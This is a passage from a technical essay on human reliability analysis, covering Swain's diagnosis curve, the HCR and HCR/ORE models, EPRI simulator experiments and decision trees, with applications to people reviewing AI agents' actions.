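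Even so, the flat part of the curve is very low. The NRC doubts that the curve is valid much beyond 60 minutes and suggests using the 60-minute value for anything longer. Doing so changes the answer by a factor of ten at most and still leaves a floor of 0.0001, a fiftieth of EdF's lowest floor. Neither figure comes from counting crews that never worked out what was wrong. An analyst who needs a probability below about 0.01 from Swain's curve is relying almost entirely on two people's judgement, and should at least check whether the conclusion still holds at the upper bound.

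The NRC also objects that the handbook uses a single curve for every kind of accident, although simulator experience shows that some are much harder to diagnose than others. More data on the tail would not resolve this objection. The three versions of the curve allow for familiarity, but a familiar emergency can still be hard to tell apart from similar ones.

### Readings at 15 and 25 minutes

For times between the rows of the first-event column, the handbook refers readers to its printed figure, which has logarithmic scales on both axes. The vertical scale in the original figure had a labelling error. The corrected figure puts the 1 on that scale where the three curves meet, at one minute.

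Joining neighbouring rows with a straight line on these axes approximates the printed curve and gives the same answer every time. Between a row at time t₁ with probability P₁ and the next at t₂ with P₂, the reading at time t is

P(t) = P₁ × (P₂ / P₁)^w, where w = ln(t / t₁) / ln(t₂ / t₁)

For 15 minutes, the neighbouring rows are 10 and 20 minutes. The weight w is ln(1.5) / ln(2) = 0.585, so the probability is 0.1 × 0.1^0.585 = 0.026. For 25 minutes, the rows are 20 and 30 minutes, w is ln(1.25) / ln(1.5) = 0.550, and the probability is 0.01 × 0.1^0.550 = 0.0028. The error factor is 10 in both cases, so the bounds are 0.0026 to 0.26 for 15 minutes and 0.00028 to 0.028 for 25 minutes.

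Other ways of interpolating give somewhat different results:

| Time for diagnosis | Both scales logarithmic | Only probability logarithmic | Neither logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 min | 0.026 | 0.032 | 0.055 |
| 25 min | 0.0028 | 0.0032 | 0.0055 |

The last column is a poor choice because it ignores how steeply the curve bends, and it roughly doubles the answer. The difference between the other two is small compared with an error factor of 10. Stating the method is still useful, because two people who read the same curve using different methods can seem to disagree.

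An error in the time matters more than the method. If an analyst estimates 20 minutes for diagnosis but could be wrong by five minutes either way, the failure probability could be anywhere from 0.0028 to 0.026. The handbook treats the available time as exact, and its error factors do not account for this uncertainty. The NRC notes that some simulator studies found up to a twentyfold difference between the earliest and latest times at which people performed an action. That variation directly affects the time left for diagnosis.

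### What the curve gives at ten seconds

The table begins at 1 minute, so it has no value for ten seconds (0.17 minutes). Extending the line between the first two rows backwards gives a probability of 6 with both axes logarithmic, or 1.24 with only probability on a logarithmic scale, and both are impossible. The only way to get a usable number is to cap the curve at 1.0, but that gives the same result for one second, ten seconds or 59 seconds. Two of the invented review steps also fall below the table's range, with 42 seconds to diagnose the payment awaiting approval and 48 seconds for each of the changed records.

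So the curve treats a ten-second review the same as a fifty-second one, although the longer review might well catch more faults. The 1.0 at one minute is the curve's starting point, not a finding that every crew fails, and it is the only value for a first event without an error factor. It gives a crew no credit for diagnosis in the first minute. This matters little for a reactor, because crews usually have much longer.

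Swain's own procedure shows that people can do better in one minute than the nominal curve's 1.0 probability of a diagnosis error. When the alarms call for an emergency shutdown of the reactor, trained operators also press the manual shutdown switches. If all the operators have that training and a written procedure backs it up, ASEP treats the chance of a diagnosis error as negligible. It assumes a correct response within one minute, with a 0.001 chance of getting the switches wrong.

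The difference is that the shutdown crew has rehearsed one response to one unmistakable signal, while the curve is for crews that have to work out what is happening. A reviewer who has learned to block any payment to a listed account may be closer to the shutdown crew, but one who has to decide whether an unfamiliar database command is safe has to make a diagnosis. Neither 1.0 nor 0.001 comes from timing people at either kind of review. An analyst can still use 1.0 as a cautious assumption for a ten-second review, as long as nobody reports it as the rate at which reviewers fail.

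## Scaling the curve by response time: the human cognitive reliability model

Swain's curve measures time in minutes, so after a given time it gives the same failure probability for an emergency that most crews work out in 30 seconds as for one that takes them 15 minutes. The human cognitive reliability (HCR) model instead measures time in multiples of the median response time. Hannaman, Spurgin and Lukic proposed it in *Human Cognitive Reliability Model for PRA Analysis*, a 1984 draft report for EPRI.

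In one invented emergency, half of crews diagnose the problem within 2 minutes, and they have 5 minutes available. In another, half diagnose it within 20 minutes, and they have 50. Swain's nominal curve gives failure probabilities of about 0.2 for the first and 0.0002 for the second. The HCR model gives both the same probability, provided the crews are doing the same kind of mental work, because the available time in each case is 2.5 times the median diagnosis time.

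Scaling the curve by response time addresses part of the NRC's complaint that Swain used one curve for both easy and hard diagnoses. It also lets analysts use the model for windows of a few seconds, not just minutes. But they have to assume that the spread of response times grows in proportion to the median. The ratio of spread to median depends on the kind of mental work, so Hannaman and colleagues drew a separate curve for each of three kinds.

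### Skill-, rule- and knowledge-based behaviour

The three kinds come from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, whose scheme He and Söffker (2023) summarise in *Quantification of human behavior levels by extending Rasmussen's SRK model*. Skill-based behaviour is smooth and practised. It needs almost no conscious attention, and people often can't explain how they do it. In rule-based behaviour, a person consciously follows a rule learned from a handbook, a colleague or past experience, and can say what the rule is. In knowledge-based behaviour, a person faces an unfamiliar situation where no known rule applies, and has to think up possible actions and check whether each would achieve the goal.

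An analyst picks one of the three for each task. Jae, in *A New Human Reliability Analysis Method Using Dynamics Concept*, describes a small event tree for making this choice, with questions such as whether the operation is routine and whether a written procedure covers it. A task with a procedure is normally rule-based, and one without is knowledge-based unless the crew has rehearsed it until it is almost a reflex. *Human Reliability Analysis* (2008), a compendium from India's Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (AERB), adds that operators who have to correct an inaccurate procedure are also doing knowledge-based work. It acknowledges that telling rule-based from knowledge-based tasks depends on the analyst's competence.

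### The equation and a worked case

Each curve is a Weibull distribution, a family that engineers often use for the time until a part fails. The probability that a crew has still not responded at time t is

P(t) = exp{ −[ (t/T½ − B) / A ]^C }

when t/T½ is greater than B, and 1 otherwise. AERB reprints these constants, which it calls interim:

| Behaviour | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 0.407 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
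| Rule-based | 0.601 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Knowledge-based | 0.791 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

B is the earliest response time, as a fraction of the median. C determines how the chance that a crew will respond in the next moment changes the longer it has gone without responding. That chance rises if C is above 1, as on the skill-based curve, and falls if C is below 1, so a crew that is stuck tends to stay stuck. This seems a reasonable way to distinguish a slow reflex from a failed attempt at reasoning.

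The constant A only stretches the curve so that half of crews have responded by the median response time. It follows from the other two constants, as A = (1 − B) / (ln 2)^(1/C), which is useful for checking the constants for misprints.

For a median of 2 minutes and a window of 5, t/T½ is 2.5:

| Behaviour | (2.5 − B) / A | Raised to the power C | Probability of no response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 4.42 | 5.95 | 0.0026 |
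| Rule-based | 3.16 | 2.82 | 0.060 |
| Knowledge-based | 2.53 | 2.10 | 0.122 |

The crew, the median and the window are the same in every row, but the probability of no response is 47 times higher with the knowledge-based label than with the skill-based one. Changing the label from skill-based to rule-based multiplies the probability by 23, and changing it from rule-based to knowledge-based doubles it. To reduce the probability to 0.01, the crew would need 4.3 minutes on the skill-based curve, 7.8 on the rule-based one and 11.7 on the knowledge-based one.

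Whether a real task is skill-based or rule-based isn't always obvious. In one of Hannaman's examples, a crew has to shut down a reactor by hand because the automatic shutdown has failed. The crew has 79 seconds, and the median response time, adjusted for stress, is 32 seconds. Hannaman treated the behaviour as skill-based, which gives a non-response probability of 0.0029. But the crew has a written procedure for this event, and an analyst who therefore classed the behaviour as rule-based would get 0.062, about 21 times as much.

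The scheme has no sharp boundaries to settle such a case. He and Söffker note that the line between skill and rule depends on a person's training and attention, and that people move between levels during a task. They sorted tasks from three human-reliability databases into the three kinds and concluded that error probabilities run continuously from one kind to the next. Jae cites a benchmark study in which crews' responses did not fall neatly into one type. If behaviour varies continuously, a 23-fold jump between neighbouring curves comes from having only three curves to choose from, and an analyst with a borderline task should calculate the result with both curves.

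### The minimum response time

The equation gives a failure probability of 1 when normalized time is below B. If the median response time is 2 minutes, no crew responds in the first 84 seconds on the skill-based curve, 72 seconds on the rule-based curve or 60 seconds on the knowledge-based curve.

| Time since the cue | Multiple of T½ | Skill-based | Rule-based | Knowledge-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
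| 60 s | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 72 s | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 84 s | 0.7 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 96 s | 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 2 min | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 min | 2 | 0.018 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 10 min | 5 | 0.00000004 | 0.0025 | 0.018 |

Some minimum is realistic, since people need time to read a display and move a hand, but the order of the three is odd. The crew with a practised reflex has the longest minimum, while the crew reasoning from scratch can succeed 24 seconds sooner. Before the median, the skill-based crew never does better than the others, and it does worse once any crew has a chance of success.

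This happens because the skill-based curve has the narrowest spread. If nearly all crews respond close to the median, the fastest can't be far ahead of it. In practice, a skill-based task usually has a shorter median as well, which puts its minimum earlier in seconds, at about 22 seconds in the shutdown example. The odd order appears when an analyst keeps the median fixed and changes only the label, as someone unsure of the label would do.

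The cut-off is also suspiciously abrupt. A lognormal curve with the same median as the skill-based HCR curve, matched to it at the point where 16 per cent of crews have yet to respond, has a sigma of about 0.32. On that lognormal curve, 13 per cent of crews have responded by 84 seconds, whereas on the HCR curve none have.

Under the HCR model, a reviewer with ten seconds has no chance of answering in time if the median response time is longer than 14.3 seconds for skill-based work, 16.7 for rule-based work or 20 for knowledge-based work. If the median is 15 seconds, the reviewer is certain to run out of time under the skill-based label but has a 25 per cent chance of answering under the knowledge-based label. This difference is not evidence that unfamiliar requests are safer to review in a hurry. Unlike Swain's curve, the HCR model produces numbers for very short windows, but just above and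 below its thresholds those numbers depend mostly on the choice of equation.

At the other end of the table, the skill-based probability after 10 minutes is about four in a hundred million. Like the lognormal, the equation sets no minimum above zero for this probability.

### Adjusting the median for experience, stress and displays

The median itself can come from simulator runs, interviews or expert judgement. The analyst then adjusts this nominal figure for three performance shaping factors:

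T½ = nominal T½ × (1 + K₁) × (1 + K₂) × (1 + K₃)

| Factor | Condition | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Experience (K₁) | Expert, well trained | −0.22 |
| | Average | 0 |
| | Novice, minimum training | 0.44 |
| Stress (K₂) | Grave emergency | 0.44 |
| | Potential emergency | 0.28 |
| | Active, no emergency | 0 |
| | Low activity, low vigilance | 0.28 or −0.28 |
| Display and controls (K₃) | Excellent | −0.22 |
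| | Good | 0 |
| | Fair | 0.44 |
| | Poor | 0.78 |
| | Extremely poor | 0.92 |

These coefficients have stayed in use longer than the Weibull curves. *HRA-Methodology Comparison on a Practical, Realistic-NPP Model Implementation* (Kancev and Hausherr, 2025) applies them, with the later lognormal curve, to 25 operator actions at the Gösgen plant in Switzerland. One action had a nominal median response time of 60 minutes. Adjustments for a potential emergency and a display rated one step below good raised it to 60 × 1.28 × 1.44, or about 111 minutes.

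The same two conditions lengthen the 2-minute median in the worked case to 3.7 minutes. The 5-minute window is then 1.36 medians long, and the probabilities of non-response become 0.17 for skill, 0.29 for rule and 0.34 for knowledge. The skill-based figure has risen 65-fold and the knowledge-based figure less than threefold, so the choice of label now makes a twofold difference instead of a 47-fold one. The label therefore matters most when the crew has plenty of time, and matters less than the estimate of the median when time is short.

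Sources disagree on the sign of the coefficient for a bored operator with little to do. AERB gives 0.28, which slows the response, while Kancev and Hausherr give −0.28, which speeds it up. In the worked case, with the rule-based label, the probability of not responding in time is 0.125 with the first value and 0.017 with the second. The positive value makes more sense, because an inattentive person is unlikely to respond faster than an alert one. None of the 25 Swiss actions used this coefficient, so the sign didn't affect that analysis. But a person watching a mostly quiet queue of AI actions is in this condition, and anyone who copies the negative value without noticing the disagreement could assume that boredom makes that person faster.

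AERB notes that these factors shift the curve's median without changing its shape, and that the model doesn't explain how they affect the operator's thinking. The model therefore can't represent a display that slows most reviewers by a second or two but leaves a few completely confused.

Jae objects that the factors aren't independent of the kind of behaviour either. Under severe stress, an operator may forget a rule and have to reason the problem out. In the worked case, a grave emergency raises the rule-based probability from 0.06 to 0.17 just by lengthening the median response time. If the stress also pushed the crew into knowledge-based work, the probability would be 0.24. An analyst who classifies the behaviour before adjusting for stress would miss that further rise.

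### The data behind the curves

According to AERB, the curves came from simulator data and small-scale tests, which are a better starting point than judgement alone. But outsiders have had trouble checking later work in the same line of research. Duffey and Saull (2006) report in *Learning Curves in Control Rooms* that they asked Hannaman for the data behind a set of later skill, rule and knowledge curves, which drew on some 200 simulator tests. Hannaman couldn't release the data and sent them a spreadsheet of the fitted curves instead. These were lognormal and had no minimum failure probability, so Hannaman then added an arbitrary one to each. Duffey and Saull also remark that little statistical data supports the separate parts of such models.

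That exchange concerned later fits and doesn't show that the 1984 constants are wrong. EPRI went on to run simulator experiments to validate its models of time-dependent actions, as Hannaman and Worledge reported in *Some developments in human reliability analysis approaches and tools* (1988).

The HCR model also lacks the error factors that Swain attached to his curve. AERB notes that it gives no uncertainty distribution for the constants or the median, and suggests varying the inputs to see how much the result changes. In the worked case, if the true median is 2.5 minutes instead of 2, a 25 per cent error, the skill-based probability rises sevenfold, from 0.0026 to 0.018, and the rule-based one doubles, from 0.06 to 0.12. Quoting the result as "0.0026" therefore suggests far more precision than the method has.

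### Labelling a reviewer of AI-written code

AERB considers the HCR model usable outside nuclear control rooms if the analyst can find out how long people take and predict how long they have. In its example of a fire brigade at a process plant, the analyst compares the time the brigade needs to contain a fire with the time before the consequences spread off site, and runs drills to check the brigade's time. Timed reviews could similarly supply the median response time for people reviewing AI outputs, but someone would still have to decide whether to label the task skill-based, rule-based or knowledge-based.

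Suppose a programmer has to approve or reject a change that an AI agent has written to a part of the program the programmer has never seen. The review seems rule-based if we ask whether the operation is routine and whether a procedure covers it, because reviewing changes is routine and the team may have a checklist. But even with a checklist item such as "check that the change handles errors correctly", the programmer still has to work out what this code does and how it could fail, which is knowledge-based behaviour by Rasmussen's definition.

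Knowledge-based is the better label for the unfamiliar change, because understanding the code is the part of the job that a fault makes difficult. This argument rests only on the definitions. The constants that come with the label describe how widely reactor crews' response times vary around their median, and the definitions are no evidence that programmers' times for reading code vary in the same way.

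A single review may also involve all three kinds of behaviour. A programmer might skim some familiar lines, use a rule to recognise a known security mistake, and then spend several minutes on one strange function. If the fault is in that function, the knowledge-based curve applies, even if the function is only a tenth of the text. Classifying the review by what most of the change looks like would be too optimistic, because the reviewer doesn't know in advance where the fault is.

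For short windows, the choice between rule-based and knowledge-based matters fairly little. It changes the estimated probability by a factor of two when the window is 2.5 times the median response time, but by a factor of seven at 5 times the median. Wrongly classifying the review as skill-based is a more serious error, and an easy one to make with experienced reviewers. Someone who has approved several hundred similar requests may well press "approve" smoothly and with little conscious attention, which closely fits the definition of skill-based behaviour. The model would then give its lowest probability, 0.0026 in the worked case.

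But that figure is only the chance that the reviewer fails to respond in time. AERB stresses that the HCR model does not strictly produce a human error probability, although analysts use its output as one. The model separates running out of time from responding wrongly and estimates only the probability of the first. A reviewer who approves a faulty change after four seconds has responded well within the window, so a habit of quick approval can lower the calculated probability while more faults get through.

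## The EPRI operator reliability experiments and the lognormal curve

EPRI tested the HCR model by timing working control-room crews as they responded to accidents in full-scale plant simulators. Spurgin and colleagues reported the results in *Operator Reliability Experiments Using Power Plant Simulators* (1990).

### Timing crews in a simulator

Kohlhepp (2005), in a thesis on how analysts use engineering judgement, says the experiments aimed to collect data on crews' responses and reliability and to find out whether the HCR model was valid. The researchers ran 40 accident scenarios and recorded the timing and specific steps of each crew's response. Kohlhepp cautions that this small collection of operator actions in no way represents every accident or every action in a plant.

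Collecting the data took so much work that EPRI later had software written to do it. *Advances in human reliability analysis methodology. Part II* (Moieni, Spurgin and Singh, 1994) describes the program, called OPERAS. OPERAS takes a feed from the simulator and logs when a malfunction starts, when each alarm goes off and when an operator acts, along with plant readings such as pressure. Observers add notes on how accurately and completely the crew responded, and the crew explains any difficulties in a debriefing.

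The analyst plots the share of crews that had not yet responded at each moment, then fits a curve through the points. With ten crews, the plotted share drops by 0.1 each time a crew responds, so any probability much below 0.1 comes from the fitted curve.

The observers' notes matter because response times alone don't show why a crew was slow or never responded. Moieni and colleagues describe a case in which an error in a written procedure left 14 or 15 crews unable to restore the main water supply to the steam generators. The utility corrected the procedure. More time would probably have done little to help crews who were following the faulty version.

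### What the experiments did to the HCR model

In *Interim results and conclusions of the EPRI operator reliability experiments program*, Worledge, Joksimovich and Spurgin (1988) called the basic HCR hypotheses "partially valid" and said more work was needed.

According to the NRC's 2006 review of these methods, the final results of the experiments did not support separate curves for skill-, rule- and knowledge-based behaviour. They also did not support adjusting the median response time for operator experience, stress or display quality. EPRI dropped the separate curves and all three adjustments, and the NRC concludes that using the original HCR model is "not defensible".

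That removes the label that made a 47-fold difference in the earlier worked case. It also removes the coefficients that Kancev and Hausherr were still applying, alongside the newer lognormal curve, to a Swiss plant in 2025. EPRI's own experiments did not confirm the 28 per cent that an analyst adds to the median for a potential emergency.

The experiments' failure to confirm the coefficients for stress and bad displays doesn't show that these factors have no effect. Simulator crews know that no reactor is at risk, so an exercise is a poor test of how a grave emergency affects people. The NRC complains that the replacement method offers no way to allow for the stress of a real accident.

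EPRI kept the idea of measuring time in multiples of the median. But one normalised curve did not fit every task, because the spread of response times around the median depended on the type of reactor and on how the cues related to the action, so EPRI used sigma to represent these differences in spread.

### The HCR/ORE formula

The replacement is called HCR/ORE, after the old model and the operator reliability experiments. It gives the non-response probability as

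P(no response) = 1 − Φ( ln(Tw / T½) / σ )

This is the lognormal formula introduced earlier, with t set to the time window, Tw.

Suppose half of crews respond within 2 minutes, sigma is 0.7 and the window is 10 minutes. The window is 5 times the median, and the natural logarithm of 5 is 1.609. Dividing by 0.7 gives 2.30. The share of a normal distribution above that point is about 0.011, which is the probability that a crew hasn't responded in time.

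| Time window | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 0.9997 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 2 min | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 min | 0.011 | 0.095 | 0.18 |
| 10 min | 0.00003 | 0.011 | 0.054 |

At 10 minutes, the estimated risk varies by a factor of about 1,900 between the smallest and largest sigma, even though the median is the same. Most of that difference arises between sigmas of 0.4 and 0.7. Measuring the median but guessing sigma therefore leaves the risk for a long window largely unknown.

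At 30 seconds, the choice of sigma makes little difference to the probability of failure, but the chance of success rises with sigma from about 0.03 per cent to 8 per cent, because a wider spread includes more very fast crews as well as more very slow ones. Unlike the HCR curves, the lognormal has no minimum response time, so the chance of success is above zero for any window, however short. This is convenient for studying ten-second reviews, but it isn't evidence that anyone can respond properly in two seconds.

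Tw has to match how the analyst measured the median. In HCR/ORE, the median is the time from the cue until the crew starts the right action, so Tw excludes both the delay before the cue and the time needed to carry out the action. Kohlhepp's version of the formula measures Tw from the initiating event and subtracts only the time to act, which works if the cue comes immediately. The NRC's 2012 guidance on human reliability in plant fires, NUREG-1921, shows the delay as a separate item.

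Leaving out the delay before the first cue can make the estimated non-response probability much too low. In one of Kim and Kim's scenarios for the Korean reactor, the crew had 40 minutes in total, the first cue came at minute 25, and the action took one minute, which left a window of 14 minutes. If the median were 5 minutes and sigma 0.7, the non-response probability would be 0.07. An analyst who forgot the delay would use 39 minutes and get 0.0017, about a fortieth of the correct value.

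The formula covers only diagnosis and starting the response, so the analyst adds a probability for getting the action wrong. EPRI's manual for the method, TR-100259, takes these probabilities from older simulator data collected by General Physics. They run from 0.01 to 0.03, and the manual recommends dividing them by 5 because the crews in the old data had less training and simulator practice. That gives 0.002 to 0.006 for controls that have no labelling problems or similar faults. In the example with a 10-minute window, slow diagnosis still adds more to the total failure probability than wrong actions do, but with σ = 0.4 it would add almost nothing.

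### If, when and before

EPRI sorted actions by how the cues relate to the response, instead of by the three kinds of behaviour. *Evaluation of Human Error Probabilities for Post-Initiating Events* (Dawson, 2007) lists five of these "cue-response structures", only three of which can be used with the curve. The NRC's fire guidance labels those three "if", "when" and "before".

| Type | What the crew has to do | Example |
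|---|---|---|
| CP1, "if" | Respond to an alarm or a changed reading | A spray in the reactor's pressure-control tank starts by mistake |
| CP2, "when" | Wait after the first cue until a reading passes a set value, then act | Start removing heat when the water in a boiling water reactor's suppression pool passes 95°F |
| CP3, "before" | Act after the first cue but before a reading reaches a limit | Inject the liquid that shuts the reactor down before the same pool reaches 110°F |

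The distinction helps with the old problem of when to start timing the crew. In a "when" task, the crew may have diagnosed the accident long ago and be waiting for the right temperature. Counting that wait as thinking time would make a competent crew look slow.

In "before" tasks, response times can differ because of strategy, even if every crew understood the problem equally quickly. The NRC's review notes that some crews inject the liquid as soon as they can, while others deliberately wait until the pool is close to its limit. An analyst who fits one lognormal to both groups will get a large sigma and may wrongly attribute it to confusion.

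The other two types are carrying out the next step of a procedure (CP4) and keeping a reading, such as the water level in a steam generator, within limits (CP5). Neither has a single response whose timing could determine success or failure, and EPRI uses a different method for them.

The same distinctions apply to people who supervise AI agents. A reviewer who gets a request to approve a payment has an "if" task. Someone told to stop an agent once its spending passes a set amount has a "when" task, and someone who can cancel a transfer until the bank completes it has a "before" task. But a person who watches a stream of actions and tries to keep an agent within bounds has a task closer to CP5, for which even nuclear analysts would not use the curve. The reviewers' sigma may still differ from that of a reactor crew with the same type of task.

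### Where sigma comes from

TR-100259 tabulates sigma values for analysts, with different values for boiling water and pressurized water reactors. In the 10-minute example, a sigma of 0.7 gives a non-response probability of 0.011. Kim and Kim's sigma of 0.57 for conventional control rooms would give 0.0024, so a fairly ordinary difference in sigma changes the result more than fourfold.

These generic values from EPRI's experiments were meant as a last resort, because conditions at a particular plant can change response times considerably. The manual recommends running the plant's own crews through the relevant accident and calculating the median and sigma from their times. If that isn't possible, the analyst should ask operators for a median and a likely range.

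The manual acknowledges that operators' estimates are weak evidence of timing, because crews are unlikely to know how long they take to act, except for a few prompt actions. They may have a better idea of the temperature or water level at which they would act, which the analyst can convert into a time using a computer model of the plant. The NRC objects that this method leaves out everything else about the accident that might slow a crew down. Most AI review has no equivalent, because a queue of code changes has no physical reading, such as a rising temperature, to convert into a time.

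A direct measurement of sigma from only ten crews is also imprecise. If their times follow a lognormal and give a sigma of 0.7, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true sigma runs from about 0.48 to 1.28. Over that interval, with a 10-minute window and a median of exactly 2 minutes, the non-response probability could be anywhere from 0.0004 to 0.10. The manual warns of large uncertainties from limited data and subjective estimates.

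EPRI's later software, the HRA Calculator, offers another way to choose sigma. Kohlhepp describes a decision tree in which the analyst answers questions about procedures, training and stress. A large sigma is supposed to indicate a difficult diagnosis, or crews that choose different strategies. So EPRI, which had removed training and stress as adjustments to the median, brought them back as influences on the spread. That may be sensible, because a poorly trained group could include a few very slow crews without having a much slower median. But the experiments' failure to support the old coefficients is not evidence for the new ones.

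For a quick first pass, the manual provides a single screening curve that needs no sigma. It is a bounding curve based on the experiments, and it includes errors in carrying out the action.

| Time window as a multiple of the median | Screening probability | Lognormal with σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.083 |
| 10 or more | 0.01 | 0.011 at 10, then falling |

From 4 to 10 medians, the screening curve is close to a lognormal with a sigma of 1.0, but it stops falling after 10 medians. The NRC considers even this curve optimistic for a first pass, and warns that any screening value below 0.1 might lead an analyst to discard an important accident too early. The NRC is more critical of a second option in the manual, which lets analysts assign values as low as 0.000001 when conditions seem very favourable. Those conditions include clear indications and a well-practised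 action, which the NRC thinks sound fairly normal.

### The evidence for a lognormal

EPRI argued that a lognormal distribution fits the experimental times "reasonably well". Outsiders could not check this properly because the data were proprietary and the full set was never made public. The NRC called for a thorough explanation of the evidence, especially because analysts apply the distribution to almost any control-room response. Until one was available, it advised using the curve with care and not relying on it alone.

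A 1987 study led by Sandia National Laboratories gives the choice some independent support. In its second phase, at the LaSalle simulator, Weston and colleagues ran crews through the accidents that a preliminary risk assessment had identified as the most important for that plant. They then grouped the recovery actions by operational similarity. One group consisted of starting a system by hand before it would have started automatically.

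Weston and colleagues first ran statistical tests to see whether the times in each group could reasonably be pooled. They then fitted a lognormal to each group's pooled times, which gave ten curves for diagnosis. This seems a better way to form categories than asking whether behaviour is skill-based or rule-based, because the response times can show that a proposed group is wrong. But all the crews came from one boiling water reactor, and a lognormal that fits the middle of the data can still be badly wrong in the tail.

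### Decision trees for long windows

EPRI didn't rely on the lognormal formula alone because of its tail. With a median response time of 2 minutes and a sigma of 0.7, the formula gives a crew with an hour to respond a non-response probability of about six in ten million. TR-100259 warns that extrapolating the lognormal to long times "could be extremely optimistic".

Dawson explains that the data behind the curves leave out crews that misdiagnosed the accident. The curve therefore describes how long crews take when they are heading for the right answer. Suppose, as an invented figure, that 3 crews in 100 settle on a wrong diagnosis and never correct it, while the rest follow the curve. The probability of failure at 10 minutes is then 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.011, or about 0.04. At an hour it has fallen only to 0.03, because the extra 50 minutes remove only the failures caused by slowness.

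To estimate the rest, EPRI paired the curve with the cause-based decision tree method. It has eight small trees, one for each way a crew could go wrong. The analyst answers a few questions about the displays, training or procedure and reads a probability off the end of the branch. Dawson reprints the values:

| What goes wrong | One of the questions | Range of values |
|---|---|---|
| The information isn't available | Is the indicator accurate? | Negligible to 0.5 |
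| Nobody pays attention to it | Is there an alarm at the critical value? | Negligible to 0.03 |
| Someone misreads or miscommunicates it | Is the indicator easy to find? | Negligible to 0.007 |
| The information is misleading | Does the procedure warn that readings may differ? | Negligible to 1.0 |
| Someone skips a step in the procedure | Is the step obvious or hidden? | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Someone misunderstands an instruction | Does the step use standard wording? | Negligible to 0.06 |
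| Someone misapplies the decision logic | Does the step contain the word "not"? | Negligible to 0.049 |
| The crew deliberately breaks the procedure | Does the crew believe the instruction is adequate? | Negligible or large |

The total is the sum of the values from the trees, after any credit for catching the mistake. Suppose operators have to monitor a reading on the front panel during a busy period, and no alarm will sound at the critical value. The second tree gives 0.015. If the relevant step is obvious and stands out in the only procedure in use, and the crew ticks off steps as it goes, the fifth tree adds 0.001. If the other six are negligible, the total is 0.016.

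Dawson says it is generally good practice to calculate both the curve and the trees and use the higher reasonable result. In this example, the curve is higher for the first nine minutes. After that the trees give the higher result, and the estimate stays at 0.016 however much longer the window is. Taking the higher figure is a slightly odd rule, because being slow and being wrong are different ways to fail and a cautious analyst could add them. The rule understates that sum by at most a factor of two, which is small compared with the effect of sigma.

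Adding an alarm would cut the value from the second tree to 0.00075 and the total to 0.00175, about a ninth of what it was. Beyond the first few minutes, an alarm would help this crew far more than a longer deadline.

Extra time can still help if it lets other people check the work. For several of the trees, a check by a spare crew member halves the error probability. According to Dawson, a technical adviser becomes available 10 to 15 minutes after the reactor shuts down, an emergency support team after an hour, and the next shift after six hours if shifts last eight. To avoid claiming too much, the analyst normally credits only one such check for each tree. Someone reviewing AI actions alone would get no comparable benefit from a six-hour window unless a colleague looked at the same action.

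The values in the trees have weaker support than the middle of the curve. Most come from Swain and Guttmann's handbook, with some changes after the EPRI experiments and other reviews. An analyst who moves from the curve to the trees therefore replaces an unrealistic extrapolation with probabilities that still depend heavily on judgement. This is probably an improvement, since the trees at least include crews that misunderstand the problem. EPRI has kept both methods, and its conference slides (EPRI, 2026) still list them for estimating errors of diagnosis.

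The trees also show how much can depend on whether people have practised with unreliable information. In the NRC's fire guidance, a fire damages some of a crew's instruments, and the emergency procedure doesn't warn that readings may be wrong. The first tree gives a failure probability of 0.05 if the crew has trained for such a fire. Without that training, the probability is 0.5 before any credit for someone catching the mistake. A reviewer who relies on an AI agent's own summary of its actions has a similar problem when the summary is wrong. The nuclear values may not apply to that reviewer, but testing reviewers with some deliberately false summaries would be a good way to find out.

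## How the curves fared against later crews

A time-reliability curve gives the expected share of crews that will still lack the right diagnosis after a given number of minutes, which can be tested in a simulator. Testing it well takes more crews than most plants employ, so the evidence is patchy. It is reasonably good for the first 20 minutes and for emergencies that crews find hard, but there is almost none for the very small probabilities that matter in many risk assessments.

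### Swain's minutes and Korean crews

Analysts in Korea used Swain's curve for Shinkori unit 3, the first APR1400 reactor, and then had to ask whether a curve from the era of dials and switches suits a fully digital control room. Jung and Lee checked this using records from the regular simulator training of 12 crews at a plant with a digital control room. Eight scenarios, containing 18 different events, gave them 125 diagnosis times. Each diagnosis time included only how long a crew took to notice the signals, work out the situation and plan a response, which is roughly what Swain's curve covers.

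To get a curve, they sorted the times from shortest to longest and gave the i-th of n times a non-response probability of 1 − i/(n + 1). The 63rd of the 125 times therefore gets a probability of 0.5, and the longest gets 1/126, or about 0.008. With 125 response times, the method can't produce a lower value, however good the crews are.

Between 1 and 10 minutes, the Korean crews' probability of failure was higher than Swain's median but lower than Swain's upper bound. After 10 minutes the two curves were close, which is respectable agreement for a curve that two people drew mostly from judgement 36 years earlier. But the smallest nonzero probability that 125 times can show is 1 in 125, or 0.008. That is roughly Swain's value at 20 minutes, so the data can't test the values at 30 minutes or an hour. The times may also not be independent, because they came from only 12 crews, about ten from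 each, and a slow crew may be slow every time.

The agreement looks weaker once the two kinds of event are separated. For the 69 times from abnormal events, the mean was 4.6 minutes and the standard deviation 2.8. For the 56 times from emergencies, the mean was 9.1 minutes and the standard deviation 2.9. If both sets are roughly lognormal, the medians are 3.9 and 8.7 minutes and the sigmas 0.56 and 0.31, which gives these probabilities:

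| Time for diagnosis | Swain's median curve | Korean abnormal events | Korean emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 min | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| 10 min | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 20 min | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

Analysts mostly use Swain's curve for emergencies, where it seems too optimistic by a factor of about three at 10 minutes. At 20 minutes it may be slightly pessimistic, though that figure depends on the lognormal assumption. Jung and Lee attribute the narrow spread in emergencies to the emergency procedures, which are more formal than those for abnormal events. A crew that has to work through a fixed list of checks will take roughly the same time, however quickly someone guesses the answer.

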